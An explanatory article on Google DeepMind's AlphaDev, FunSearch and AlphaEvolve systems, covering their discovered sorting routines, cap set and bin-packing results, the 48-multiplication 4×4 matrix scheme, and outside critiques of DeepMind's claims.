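# Google DeepMind's algorithm discovery systems: AlphaDev, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

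## Searching for algorithms automatically, and AlphaDev's sorting routines

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer follows to turn an input into a result, for example by sorting a list of names alphabetically. Most programmers never write basic algorithms themselves but call ready-made versions from shared libraries, so the same few lines of sorting code run on a very large number of machines. Removing even one step from a routine that runs trillions of times a day can save significant computing time. But engineers have been optimizing these routines for decades, so further savings are hard to find by hand.

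Between 2023 and 2025, Google DeepMind published AlphaDev, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, three systems that automatically search for better algorithms. In each system, a generator proposes a program, and another program, called the evaluator, runs it and gives it a numerical score without human judgement. The score guides the next proposal, and the process repeats. This works best where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. It also depends heavily on the evaluator, because gaps in the tests let bad programs score well.

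AlphaDev's generator learns by reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn a higher numerical reward. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve instead use a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on text and code that writes new text and code when prompted. They pair it with evolutionary search, which keeps a pool of candidates, alters the better ones, scores the results and repeats. Some of the programs these systems search for, such as sorting routines, have to be exactly right. Others are heuristics, rules that usually give a good answer quickly but don't guarantee the best one.

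### Sorting as a single-player game

Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues introduced AlphaDev in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, published in Nature in June 2023. Their main target was sorting three, four or five numbers. Such small sorts matter because sorting one long list can require thousands of them. Bingmann, Marianczuk and Sanders explain in *Engineering Faster Sorters for Small Sets of Items* that the methods that are fastest on large sets have overheads that make them inefficient on small ones. A library therefore splits a long list into pieces and passes the smallest to special routines.

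AlphaDev writes in assembly language, the human-readable form of a processor's instructions. Each instruction does one small thing, such as copying a number from memory into a register (a storage slot inside the processor), comparing two registers, or copying a number only if the last comparison had a certain result, which programmers call a conditional move. The game starts with an empty program, and AlphaDev adds one instruction to the end on each turn.

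Before each move, AlphaDev's neural network receives the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory after that program has run on a fixed set of inputs. The reward depends on correctness and speed. To check correctness, the evaluator runs the program on every possible ordering of the inputs, including ties. There are 13 orderings for three numbers, 75 for four and 541 for five. Because the programs only compare and copy numbers, sorting every ordering correctly amounts to a proof that the program works. To score speed, the evaluator either penalises each extra instruction or uses a measured running time.

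The number of orderings is 4,683 for six numbers and 47,293 for seven, so the team wanted a faster test. A classical theorem provides one for sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of compare-and-swap steps. If a network sorts every list of zeros and ones, it sorts every list. In the paper's supplement, Mankowitz and colleagues show that the theorem fails for assembly programs in general. Their counterexample has 26 instructions, two fewer than the best correct four-element program they had. It sorts every list of four zeros and ones but cannot sort 4, 3, 2, 1. If the search had relied on the zero-one test alone, it could have returned an incorrect program as a record. The team made the theorem hold by restricting where conditional moves may appear, and used it for lists of six to eight numbers.

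AlphaDev chooses instructions using an extended version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier system for chess, shogi and Go. Its neural network assigns a probability to each possible next instruction and estimates the reward still to come. Monte Carlo tree search then tries out many continuations, following the network's probabilities closely at first and then shifting towards branches with a high estimated reward. AlphaDev picks an instruction with a probability that depends on how often the search visited it. Training then adjusts the network to match those visit counts, so the next search starts from better guesses.

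One wrong instruction can ruin a whole program, so this game is hard to learn. The team made it easier by ruling out some moves in advance, such as making two comparisons in a row or reading memory locations out of order. They also had the network estimate correctness and running time separately, so AlphaDev had to time less than 0.002% of the programs it generated. Training took at most two days on up to 16 cores of Google's AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), with up to 512 further processes playing games on newer TPUs.

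### How the three-element routine saves an instruction

The human benchmark for sorting three numbers is a sorting network with three steps. If the positions are labelled A, B and C, the first step puts B and C in order, the second A and C, and the third A and B. Each step takes four assembly instructions: one copies a value to a spare register, one compares the two values, and two conditional moves swap them if needed. Another three instructions load the numbers from memory and three store them again, for a total of 18.

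Take the list 2, 3, 1. Step one turns it into 2, 1, 3, so now A = 2, B = 1 and C = 3. Between them, the remaining two steps compute:

- first position: min(A, B, C) = 1
- second position: max(min(A, C), B) = 2
- third position: max(A, C) = 3

But step one has already guaranteed that B is no larger than C, so min(A, B) equals min(A, B, C). AlphaDev's program computes the shorter expression.

AlphaDev's program saves one copy instruction. Step three of the ordinary network compares B with min(A, C) and must copy one of the two values before overwriting it. In AlphaDev's program, the original A is still in its own register at that point, so the program compares A with B and overwrites A directly, which leaves 17 instructions. Mankowitz and colleagues call this the "swap move". They also describe a "copy move", which uses a similar guarantee to drop a redundant term from part of an eight-element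 network.

AlphaDev's routine for sorting four numbers used 28 instructions, the same number as the human benchmark. Its routine for five numbers used 42, compared with the benchmark's 46. A modified version of AlphaDev saved three instructions when sorting six numbers, two for seven and one for eight.

The number of instructions is a reasonable proxy for a program's speed only if the program has no branches, which are points where it jumps to one piece of code or another. Mankowitz and colleagues found a correlation of at least 0.98 between length and running time for the straight-line routines they tested. For routines that accept *up to* four numbers, which need branches, the correlation was −0.02, and for up to five it was −0.68.

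For the branching routines, the team optimised measured running time. Each measurement ran a program on 10,000 random inputs and read the processor's cycle counter. The team took the fifth percentile of many measurements, assuming that interference from other software mostly slows a program down and rarely speeds it up. They used ten machines during training and 100 for the final comparison. AlphaDev's branching routines were about 4% to 6% faster than the human ones. On an unrelated programming-contest problem, AlphaDev found a 29-instruction program that ran faster than a 13-instruction human solution because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

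DeepMind also applied AlphaDev to hashing, which turns a piece of data into a short code that a computer uses to find the data quickly. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, Mankowitz and Michi (2023) report a hashing routine that is 30% faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes. They estimate that the routine, which Google released in its open-source C++ library Abseil, runs trillions of times a day. The Nature paper mentions hashing only as a possible use, so the 30% figure rests on the announcement.

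### Why 70% shrinks to 1.7%

According to the announcement, sorting became up to 70% faster for short sequences and about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000 elements. Both figures come from tests inside libc++, the C++ standard library of the open-source compiler project LLVM.

The gap between them arises because AlphaDev's routines speed up only the small sorts within a long one, and the rest of the work takes as long as before. The largest test had 262,144 (2^18) elements. Halving a list of that size until the pieces hold four elements takes 16 rounds, and every round passes over the whole list.

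Even 1.7% is among the better results. Mankowitz and colleagues tested three types of number on three processors. At 262,144 elements, AlphaDev's routines ranged from 2.8% faster (64-bit integers on an AMD chip) to 1.2% slower (floating-point numbers on an Intel chip), with no clear difference for 32-bit integers on the AMD chip.

The 70% speedup is measured against the library's old routines, while the instruction counts compare AlphaDev with sorting networks, which the library did not use. The old routines had branches. A modern processor guesses which way a branch will go and loses time when it guesses wrong, which happens often when the numbers are in random order. AlphaDev's routines avoid this delay because they have no branches. The table shows both comparisons, with running times for 32-bit integers on the Intel chip.

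| Elements | Instructions, sorting network | Instructions, AlphaDev | Fall in running time against the old library code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 17 | 55% |
| 4 | 28 | 28 | 64% |
| 5 | 46 | 42 | 71% |

AlphaDev saved no instructions in the four-element row, yet the time still fell by 64%. So although Mankowitz and colleagues credit the library gains to both the branchless code and the swap move, most of the gains almost certainly came from the branchless code.

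Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues had already tried that idea in *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (2015). They used branchless sorting networks to sort the short sublists produced by Quicksort, a standard method for long lists, and measured significant speed-ups. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) tested AlphaDev's own routines inside Quicksort and reported smaller gains. The routines for three to five elements made a negligible difference on randomly ordered arrays. The full set, for three to eight elements, gave a speed-up of about 1.25 times at 10,000 elements, and less on larger arrays.

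### Into the C++ library

The code reached users well before the paper appeared. DeepMind's Marco Gelmi submitted it to LLVM on 24 January 2022 as *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (Gelmi, 2022), where he told reviewers that reinforcement learning had generated the functions. The LLVM developer Nikolas Klauser (2022) committed the change on 8 April, fourteen months before the Nature article. According to Mankowitz and colleagues, nobody had changed these routines in over a decade.

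The team had first translated the assembly into C++, so the library's code sets which comparisons happen and in what order, and the compiler determines the exact instructions.

LLVM still includes the code, although a tidy-up in August 2024 reorganised the branchless functions, according to its change log. In a recent revision of the source code, the swap move is a function called "partially sorted swap". The three-element routine uses it once. The five-element routine uses it three times, which accounts for the drop from 46 instructions to 43 in the version the team chose for the library. The four-element routine consists of five plain compare-and-swap steps, the same as a textbook network. libc++ uses these branchless routines only for plain numbers in ordinary ascending or descending order, and still runs branching code for text or more complicated records.

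### How new were the routines?

The Nature paper claims that a brute-force search proved that no program for sorting three elements can be shorter than 17 instructions. Within weeks, the independent researcher Cassio Neri had two counterexamples. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gives a 14-instruction program that uses a loop and a 15-instruction program with no loop or branch. The 15-instruction program makes three comparisons, packs the results into a single number and uses it to look up, in a small table, where each value belongs.

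Neri also timed a plain C++ version that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. AlphaDev's routine took 6% to 29% longer, depending on the processor and compiler. Neri thought somebody had very likely written his version before.

Ullrich and Hack (2024), working outside DeepMind, searched every program built from copies, comparisons and conditional moves, and found none shorter than AlphaDev's three-element routine. (In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, they give the minimum as 11 instructions because they leave out the six that load and store the numbers.) Neri's programs are shorter because they use instructions outside that set. DeepMind's claim is therefore wrong as worded, but right if limited to that set, which was presumably what AlphaDev could use.

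Ullrich and Hack's main result is a stronger challenge to AlphaDev's approach, because their search involves no learning. It builds programs one instruction at a time and runs each partial program on all orderings of the input at once. As a program sorts, different starting orders become the same arrangement, so the number of distinct arrangements left measures progress. The search extends the most promising programs first. It drops any that have overwritten a number they can't recover, merges those that behave identically, and in its fastest setting discards those that lag behind the best program of the previous length.

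On an ordinary notebook computer, this took 97 milliseconds for three elements, 2.4 seconds for four and 11 minutes for five. AlphaDev took about 6 minutes, 30 minutes and 17.5 hours on TPUs. Ullrich and Hack took the AlphaDev times from DeepMind's published results because they could not run the system themselves. They also designed their shortcuts by hand for sorting, while AlphaDev is a more general learner. Ullrich and Hack presented the work in March 2025 in the distinguished papers session of CGO, a conference on code generation.

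The programs they found were also slightly faster. On lists of three numbers, their best took 5.8 milliseconds to sort a test set, compared with 6.7 for AlphaDev's and 6.6 for a simple routine they wrote by hand in C++. Inside Quicksort, the gap between their best routine and AlphaDev's narrowed to under 4%. Neri's best entry was slower than AlphaDev's on its own but faster inside Quicksort, which suggests that differences this small depend a good deal on the test.

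For four elements, Ullrich and Hack proved with an exhaustive search, which took two weeks of computing, that the textbook network is as short as possible with these instructions. AlphaDev therefore could only match its length.

Changing the permitted instructions increased speed more than searching harder among the old ones. Many processors have instructions that take the minimum or maximum of two numbers, and Ullrich and Hack's three-element routine using them ran about 20% faster than their best one built from conditional moves. *Faster Sorting Beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* (2023), a technical report from the company mimicry, describes further speed-ups of up to three times. In Ullrich and Hack's tests, mimicry's four-element routine, which works on several numbers at once, was about 15% faster than AlphaDev's on its own but marginally slower inside Quicksort.

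The case for learning is stronger where programs have branches. Mankowitz and colleagues compared AlphaDev with a random search that repeatedly alters a program and mostly accepts changes that improve it. The random search never found a correct sorting routine when it started from nothing. It matched AlphaDev on the straight-line routines for three, four and five numbers, with less computing, when it started from a near-optimal routine. AlphaDev found faster branching routines than the random search did, even when the random search started from a near-optimal one. AlphaDev examined at most 12 million programs for these routines, while the random search examined up to 31 trillion. Ullrich and Hack did not attempt branching routines, so their result does not contradict this finding.

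However, all of these programs are tiny. Mankowitz and Michi acknowledged that working in assembly is limited as an algorithm grows, and wrote that they were exploring whether AlphaDev could optimise code directly in languages such as C++.

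## FunSearch: cap sets and packing rules found by a language model

DeepMind published FunSearch six months after AlphaDev. FunSearch uses an LLM to write Python, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of assembly instructions as AlphaDev was. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2023) first tried the system on the cap set problem, a question about points on a grid.

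### The cap set problem

Take a grid in which every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if, in each coordinate, their values are either all the same or all different. In two dimensions the grid has nine points and 12 lines. These are the rows, the columns, the diagonals and some lines that leave the grid on one side and re-enter on the other, such as (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1). A cap set is a set of points that contains no line. The filled circles show one with four points:

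| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ● | ● | ○ |
| 1 | ● | ● | ○ |
| 2 | ○ | ○ | ○ |

A cap set here cannot have five points. Each row can hold at most two of them, so the three rows would have to hold two, two and one. Three lines run from the lone point through the other two rows, and together they cover all six points there. Four of those six points belong to the set, so one of the three lines must contain two of them. That line also contains the lone point, so it has three points of the set, which a cap set does not allow.

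Mathematicians know the maximum size of a cap set only for dimensions one to six, where it is 2, 4, 9, 20, 45 and 112. A computer can easily check whether a set qualifies. For 512 points, it goes through the 130,816 pairs, works out the third point on each pair's line and confirms that this point is not in the set. Finding a large cap set is hard because each extra dimension triples the number of points in the grid, which cubes the number of possible sets. *FunSearch*, a set of lecture slides by co-author Omar Fawzi (2026), gives the eight-dimensional grid 6,561 points and about seven million lines. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the search space at around 3^1,600, a number with more than 700 digits.

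Mathematicians also ask how fast the maximum size grows with the dimension n. The nth root of the largest cap set's size approaches a fixed number, called the capacity, as n increases. The capacity is at least 2, because the points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 form a cap set of size 2^n, and at most 3, because the whole grid has 3^n points. Ellenberg and Gijswijt lowered the upper bound to 2.756 in 2017.

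Combining small cap sets into large ones gives higher lower bounds on the capacity. The simplest method joins the coordinates of each point in one set to those of each point in another. Repeating this with the 112-point set in six dimensions shows that the capacity is at least the sixth root of 112, about 2.195.

A more efficient method uses an admissible set, a collection of vectors of 0s, 1s and 2s that specifies how to combine cap sets. All its vectors have the same number of nonzero entries, but no two have them in exactly the same positions. Any three vectors must also have a position where their entries are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2, in some order. Edel used this kind of construction in 2004 to reach a lower bound of 2.2174. *New lower bounds for cap sets* (Tyrrell, 2023) raised it to 2.2180, the first improvement in nearly 20 years.

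### How FunSearch works

A person first writes an evaluator and a skeleton program that is complete except for one function. For cap sets, the evaluator counts the points in the set. The skeleton goes through the grid in order of priority and adds each point that does not complete a line. The LLM writes the missing function, which sets the priorities. The skeleton builds a valid cap set whatever that function is, so the score depends only on the set's size.

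The first version of the function gives every point a priority of zero. The skeleton then takes the points in numerical order and ends up with exactly those that contain no 2, which makes four in two dimensions and 256 in eight. From there FunSearch repeats a loop:

1. It picks one of ten "islands", which are separate pools of programs, and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
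2. It places them in a prompt in order of score, named `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, and adds an empty function named `priority_v2`.
3. The LLM fills in the empty function, four times for each prompt.
4. The evaluator runs each new program and discards any that crash, produce invalid output, or exceed 30 seconds or 2 GB of memory.
5. The surviving programs join the same island with their scores.

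FunSearch keeps its programs on separate islands because a single pool can fill up with variations on one mediocre idea. Every four hours, it clears the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each one with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

The team used Codey, a Google LLM for writing code, without further training. They preferred a fast model to a better but slower one, and drew about a million samples to get their results.

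### Why search for a program instead of a set?

One admissible set that FunSearch found contains 237,984 vectors, but the priority function used to build it has fewer than 20 lines. Most large sets have no pattern, so no short program produces them. Searching among short programs therefore excludes these sets, which helps only if some of the best sets have a pattern.

In the paper's supplement, the team compared FunSearch with a SAT solver, a standard program for finding values that satisfy a list of logical constraints. They ran 1,024 copies of the solver for at least 50 hours each. The solver found a full-size admissible set of length 9 but failed at lengths 10, 11 and 12, where FunSearch succeeded. The solver reached length 11 when the team added constraints that Tyrrell had worked out by hand.

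DeepMind had also tried reinforcement learning, AlphaDev's method, directly on cap sets. Alhussein Fawzi, another co-author, told the computer scientist Ernest Davis that it did not scale to large problems. In a critical review, *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, Davis (2024) doubts that brevity explains FunSearch's success, because a brute-force program of about 40 lines would find the exact maximum in any dimension, given unlimited time. That is a fair objection to the team's looser remarks about short programs, but FunSearch looks for programs that are both short and fast, and the brute-force program would never finish within a 30-second limit.

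### What it found

In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set with 512 points, up from the previous record of 496. Only four of 140 runs reached it. The new set does not by itself improve the lower bound on the capacity, because the eighth root of 512 is 2.181, which is below the bound from the 112-point set.

Admissible sets were easier, and all 15 runs on them beat Tyrrell's bound. A full-size set of length 12 raised the bound to 2.2184. The team then read the code and noticed that it used only the remainder of each position's number after division by four. It therefore treated positions 0, 4 and 8 as a group, and the other nine as three similar groups. The team checked the set and found that rotating the entries within any group left the set unchanged.

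The researchers rewrote the skeleton to build only sets with this symmetry, which greatly reduced the search space. FunSearch then found a full-size set of length 15, with 3,003 vectors, and the partial set of length 24, with 237,984 vectors. These raised the bound to 2.2194 and 2.2202, respectively.

The team used the 3,003-vector problem to test which parts of FunSearch matter, with five runs of each version:

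| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Complete FunSearch | 2 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 |
| One island instead of ten | 0 |
| No evolution, only the initial prompt | 0 |
| No skeleton | 0 |
| StarCoder, an open model, instead of Codey | 0 |
| Random changes to the code instead of an LLM | 0 |

Five runs are too few to separate the first two rows. The average scores are more informative, and they fell most without the skeleton or without evolution. StarCoder still found sets large enough to beat the old capacity bound, so the choice of LLM mattered less. Random changes got stuck at least 240 vectors short, even after more than 50 million programs.

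The LLM's advantage was greatest early on. According to figures Davis obtained from the team, the best run began 1,161 vectors short of the full set and was 468 short after 840 calls to the LLM. Random changes needed more than a million programs to get within 800 vectors of the full set. Finding the full set took about two million programs, which the team estimate would cost $800 to $1,400 on rented hardware.

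### Do the records still stand?

*Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (Holden, 2026) reports that the 512-point set was still the record in November 2026. In nine dimensions, FunSearch had only matched mathematicians' existing record of 1,082 points. Holden raised it to 1,104, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to help explore constructions and write code.

Holden's method also connects the 512-point set to the Hill cap, an older 112-point set in six dimensions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had simplified FunSearch's program into an explicit rule and noticed that it resembled the Hill cap. Holden starts from a cap set that stays the same when two of its coordinates change sign (with 2 counting as −1), and replaces those two coordinates with four. If the original set has s points, and c of them have zeros in both coordinates, the new set has 4(s + c) points. For the Hill cap this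 gives 4 × (112 + 16) = 512, and a change of coordinates turns the result into FunSearch's set. Applying the method to a 236-point set from 1994, with c = 40, gives the new record of 1,104 points.

Later work beat FunSearch's capacity record. *X-evolve* (Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which also used an LLM, reached 2.2203 with an admissible set of 1,270,863 vectors. Naslund later announced 2.22175, and Lu (2026) proved a bound above 2.2292 in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*. Lu's gain over FunSearch is about four times FunSearch's gain over Tyrrell. Lu used a different kind of construction, in which the building blocks may contain lines as long as the way the blocks are combined keeps those lines out of the finished set.

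*Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (Hametner and Tyrrell, 2026) proves that for every cap set, including any record holder, there is another in a higher dimension with a strictly better growth rate.

### Packing bins

The team also applied FunSearch to online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Two common heuristics are first fit, which puts the item in the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which puts it in the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that scores every bin for each new item.

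The table gives the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum. The OR sets are standard benchmarks with item sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100. Item sizes in the Weibull sets follow a bell-like distribution common in scheduling.

| Test set | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 (120 items) | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR4 (1,000 items) | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
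| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The evolved rules avoid leaving small, useless gaps. Suppose an item of size 60 arrives when one bin has 79 units free and another has 150. Best fit chooses the first bin and leaves a gap of 19, which no later item can fill because the smallest has size 20. FunSearch's best rule for the OR sets scores the first bin 0.98 and the second 0.99, so the item goes into the second. A placement that leaves a gap of 2 or less scores 4.

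This rule depends on the sizes of future items. Romera-Paredes and colleagues showed that their heuristics work on longer lists than those in training, but the items came from the same distribution. *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants* (2025), which includes an independent re-implementation of the method, confirms that FunSearch's heuristic beats best fit on all four OR sets.

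Results on other data are less favourable. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) re-tests five LLM-generated heuristics on much more varied collections of items. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) reports that benchmarking of this kind has shown that many such heuristics overfit and do poorly outside narrow groups of problems. *HiFo-Prompt* (2025) introduces a competing system, and FunSearch's heuristic beats that system's in only one combination of bin capacity and list length. FunSearch is therefore better at tailoring a rule to known data than at finding a general replacement for best fit. A tailored rule can still be useful to someone with a steady supply of similar items, such as a data center operator scheduling jobs.

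### Credit and publicity

Davis objects strongly to how DeepMind and the press presented the work. In DeepMind's announcement, *FunSearch*, Alhussein Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) said they would extend the system to "society's pressing scientific and engineering challenges". Technology Review reported that DeepMind had used an LLM to "crack" a famous unsolved problem. Davis sees essentially no reason to expect the wider benefits, and complains that the paper does not say which other problems the team tried. The press claim was wrong, because FunSearch improved lower bounds and left the cap set problem open. The paper is more careful and acknowledges that 2.2202 is still far from the upper bound.

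Davis also argues that the LLM showed little mathematical understanding, since nobody told it what problem it was working on. This is slightly overstated, because the functions in the supplement carry a one-line comment about adding a vector "to the cap set", and the prompts consist of such functions. But the prompts left out the skeleton and the evaluator, so even a brilliant mathematician given the same prompts would have had little to work with. Romera-Paredes and colleagues largely agree, and describe the LLM as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". AlphaEvolve later gave its LLMs far more context.

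For the symmetry that led to 2.2202, Davis gives "99.99% of the credit" to Jordan Ellenberg, the co-author who had helped prove the upper bound of 2.756. The human contribution was large, since FunSearch raised the lower bound by only 0.0004 without the symmetry and by 0.0022 with it. Yet the team had not known to look for this symmetry. Fewer than 1% of full-size sets of length 12 have it, but all three FunSearch runs that found a full-size set found a symmetric one.

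The team's main argument for FunSearch is that mathematicians can learn from its programs. "When I study them, I learn something," Ellenberg said in the announcement. The team also used FunSearch to make the length-12 program clearer, by slightly lowering a program's score for each high-priority vector that the skeleton had to reject. The new version was longer but showed the groups of positions more plainly. Davis accepts that readable code made the discovery possible and calls the exchange with Ellenberg the most interesting part of the project.

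He doubted that it would happen again and called FunSearch one of the "most niche and least promising" ways to apply AI to mathematics. That forecast has not held up. By June 2026, Omar Fawzi was describing the approach as very widely used and crediting AlphaEvolve with helping to advance work on hundreds of mathematical problems.

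## AlphaEvolve: how it works and what it found in mathematics

FunSearch could rewrite only one short function, and its LLM received almost no information about the problem. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, edits whole files of code, and its prompts can include a full description of the task.

### One cycle of the search

The user supplies a program that runs, however crude, and an evaluator that returns one or more scores. Comments in the code mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change, and everything outside them stays fixed. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, illustrate the cycle with a program that trains a small image classifier:

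1. AlphaEvolve draws a program to improve from its database, along with earlier ones as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from them. In the example, the prompt shows an older program that classified 79.6% of images correctly, the current one at 86.2%, and rules for proposing a change. The user can add equations, hints or whole research papers.
3. A Gemini model replies with edits. Each one gives an exact passage to find and the text that should replace it. Here the edits double the network's blocks from three to six and change the training method.
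4. The evaluator runs the edited program on easy tests, and moves on to harder and costlier ones only if the program does well.
5. The program joins the database with its scores.

Two models share the third step. Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly supplies many ideas, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplies better ones. The database combines FunSearch's islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best program of each kind, so an unusual program can survive without having the highest score overall. The LLM can also suggest instructions for its own prompts, and AlphaEvolve evolves these instructions in a separate database.

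Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | One function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | Any |
| LLM samples needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of larger LLMs | No benefit | Better results |
| Evaluation | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on AI chips |
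| Scores | One | Several at once |

Scoring programs on extra measures can help even when the user cares about only one. Novikov and colleagues suggest that programs which excel on different measures are built differently, so using them together gives the LLM more varied examples.

Ernest Davis, who had criticized FunSearch, published *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) three weeks after the system was announced. He calls the drop from millions of LLM samples to thousands "remarkable and unexpected" and would like to know how DeepMind achieved it. Better models and fuller prompts presumably helped. Another reason is that AlphaEvolve usually evolves a program that searches for a mathematical object, whereas FunSearch evolved one that builds it. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. A single LLM call can therefore lead to a search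 through millions of candidates, as Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues explain in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025). This reduces the number of LLM calls but not necessarily the total computing, since evaluating one program can take about 100 compute-hours.

Davis also doubts that AlphaEvolve can handle every programming language, because he found no experiment outside Python. He seems to have missed one that Novikov and colleagues describe, in which AlphaEvolve edited a chip circuit written in Verilog, a hardware language.

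### Which parts matter?

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and ran each version three times. On matrix multiplication, they removed evolution (by giving the LLM the same starting program every time), the background in the prompt, the evolved prompts, the stronger model, and the freedom to edit more than one function. On a sphere-packing problem, they tested only two of these changes, removing evolution in one version and the background in the other. Every removal made the results worse for the same amount of computing.

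The best choice of model depends on the problem. Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong LLM with one that was about 15 times cheaper per word read and 30 times cheaper per word written. On a fairly easy problem in analysis, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but still beat the published record at the lowest cost, a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs with only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that included a weaker one, perhaps because the weaker model's odder suggestions added variety.

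### Matrix multiplication as tensor rank

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two matrices is one of the most common operations in computing. Suppose the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h). The top right entry of their product is af + bh, which takes two multiplications. The method taught in school calculates all four entries this way, so it uses eight multiplications.

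In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs seven multiplications. He computed the top right entry as a(f − h) + (a + b)h, where the two ah terms cancel. This still takes two multiplications, but he reused both results in other entries.

Every scheme of this kind computes r products and adds them in different combinations to get the answer. Each product multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second. The weights of one product define a simple three-dimensional grid of numbers, called a tensor, and the r simple tensors must add up exactly to the tensor that represents matrix multiplication. The smallest r that works is called the tensor rank.

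For 4×4 matrices, the target tensor has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 entries, of which 64 are 1 and the rest 0. A scheme with 48 products has 2,304 weights to choose, which must satisfy 4,096 equations at once. A computer can check a proposed scheme almost instantly, but finding one is very hard. Nobody knows the rank even for 3×3 matrices, where the best known scheme uses 23 multiplications.

A low rank saves multiplications at every level of recursion because the entries of a matrix can themselves be matrices. Strassen's method treats a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. A 1,024×1,024 matrix is a 4×4 grid of 256×256 blocks, each of which is a 4×4 grid of smaller blocks, and so on for five levels. The school method takes 1,073,741,824 multiplications at this size. A method that uses 49 multiplications for each 4×4 grid takes 49^5 = 282,475,249, and one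 that uses 48 takes 48^5 = 254,803,968, about 10% fewer.

AlphaEvolve found the 48 products indirectly, by improving a program that searches for them. It started from a standard program that takes random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error. One improved version came from 15 successive changes, which added random noise, a penalty for very large weights and a pull towards whole and half numbers. The evaluator ran each program from many random starts and recorded the lowest rank the program reached and how often it did so. The evaluator also rounded the weights to whole or half numbers, so a scheme that was only approximately right could not pass.

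The evolved programs beat the best known results for 14 matrix sizes. Multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix took 63 multiplications instead of 66, and multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×6 matrix took 90 instead of 93. The result that drew the most attention was a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices in 48 multiplications, using complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part).

### Was it the first advance in 56 years?

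Novikov and colleagues describe the 48-multiplication scheme as the first improvement on Strassen's method "in this setting" in 56 years. Schemes with fewer multiplications already existed for other settings. Waksman showed in 1970 that 46 multiplications are enough if the entries commute (xy = yx), as ordinary numbers do. Blocks of a matrix do not commute, so Waksman's method can't be applied recursively. AlphaTensor, DeepMind's 2022 reinforcement learning system, found a 47-multiplication scheme that does work recursively, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0.

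Sources disagree on whether AlphaEvolve's scheme was the first with 48 multiplications, even among complex schemes. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, writing in February 2026, cite a complex one that Kaporin published in 2024. The research group Epoch AI, like DeepMind, credits AlphaEvolve. If the citation to Kaporin is right, DeepMind's claim to be first is wrong, though Strassen's record of 49 would still have stood for 55 years.

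Davis had a more practical objection. Most applications multiply real matrices, and one complex multiplication takes three real ones. AlphaEvolve's scheme would then need between 50 and 144 real multiplications, depending on how many of the 48 are truly complex. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic soon answered this objection by publishing a version with 48 multiplications and no complex numbers, which works in any number system that allows division by 2.

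The extra additions are a more lasting drawback. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations. Winograd's refinement of Strassen's method, applied twice, needs 49 multiplications and 165 other operations. The new scheme therefore saves one multiplication but adds 39 other operations. This isn't worthwhile when the matrix entries are single numbers, but it is when they are large blocks, because multiplying two blocks takes far more work than adding them. The September 2026 paper still builds on 48 multiplications, which suggests that nobody had reached 47 outside arithmetic modulo 2.

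### The exponent, and a tougher test of evolution

Mathematicians also study how the number of operations grows as matrices become very large. Strassen's method takes about n^2.807 operations for n×n matrices, and the 48-multiplication scheme lowers the exponent to 2.792. Theorists had long since found methods with much lower exponents, reaching 2.371339 by 2025, but these are useless in practice because they are faster only for impossibly large matrices.

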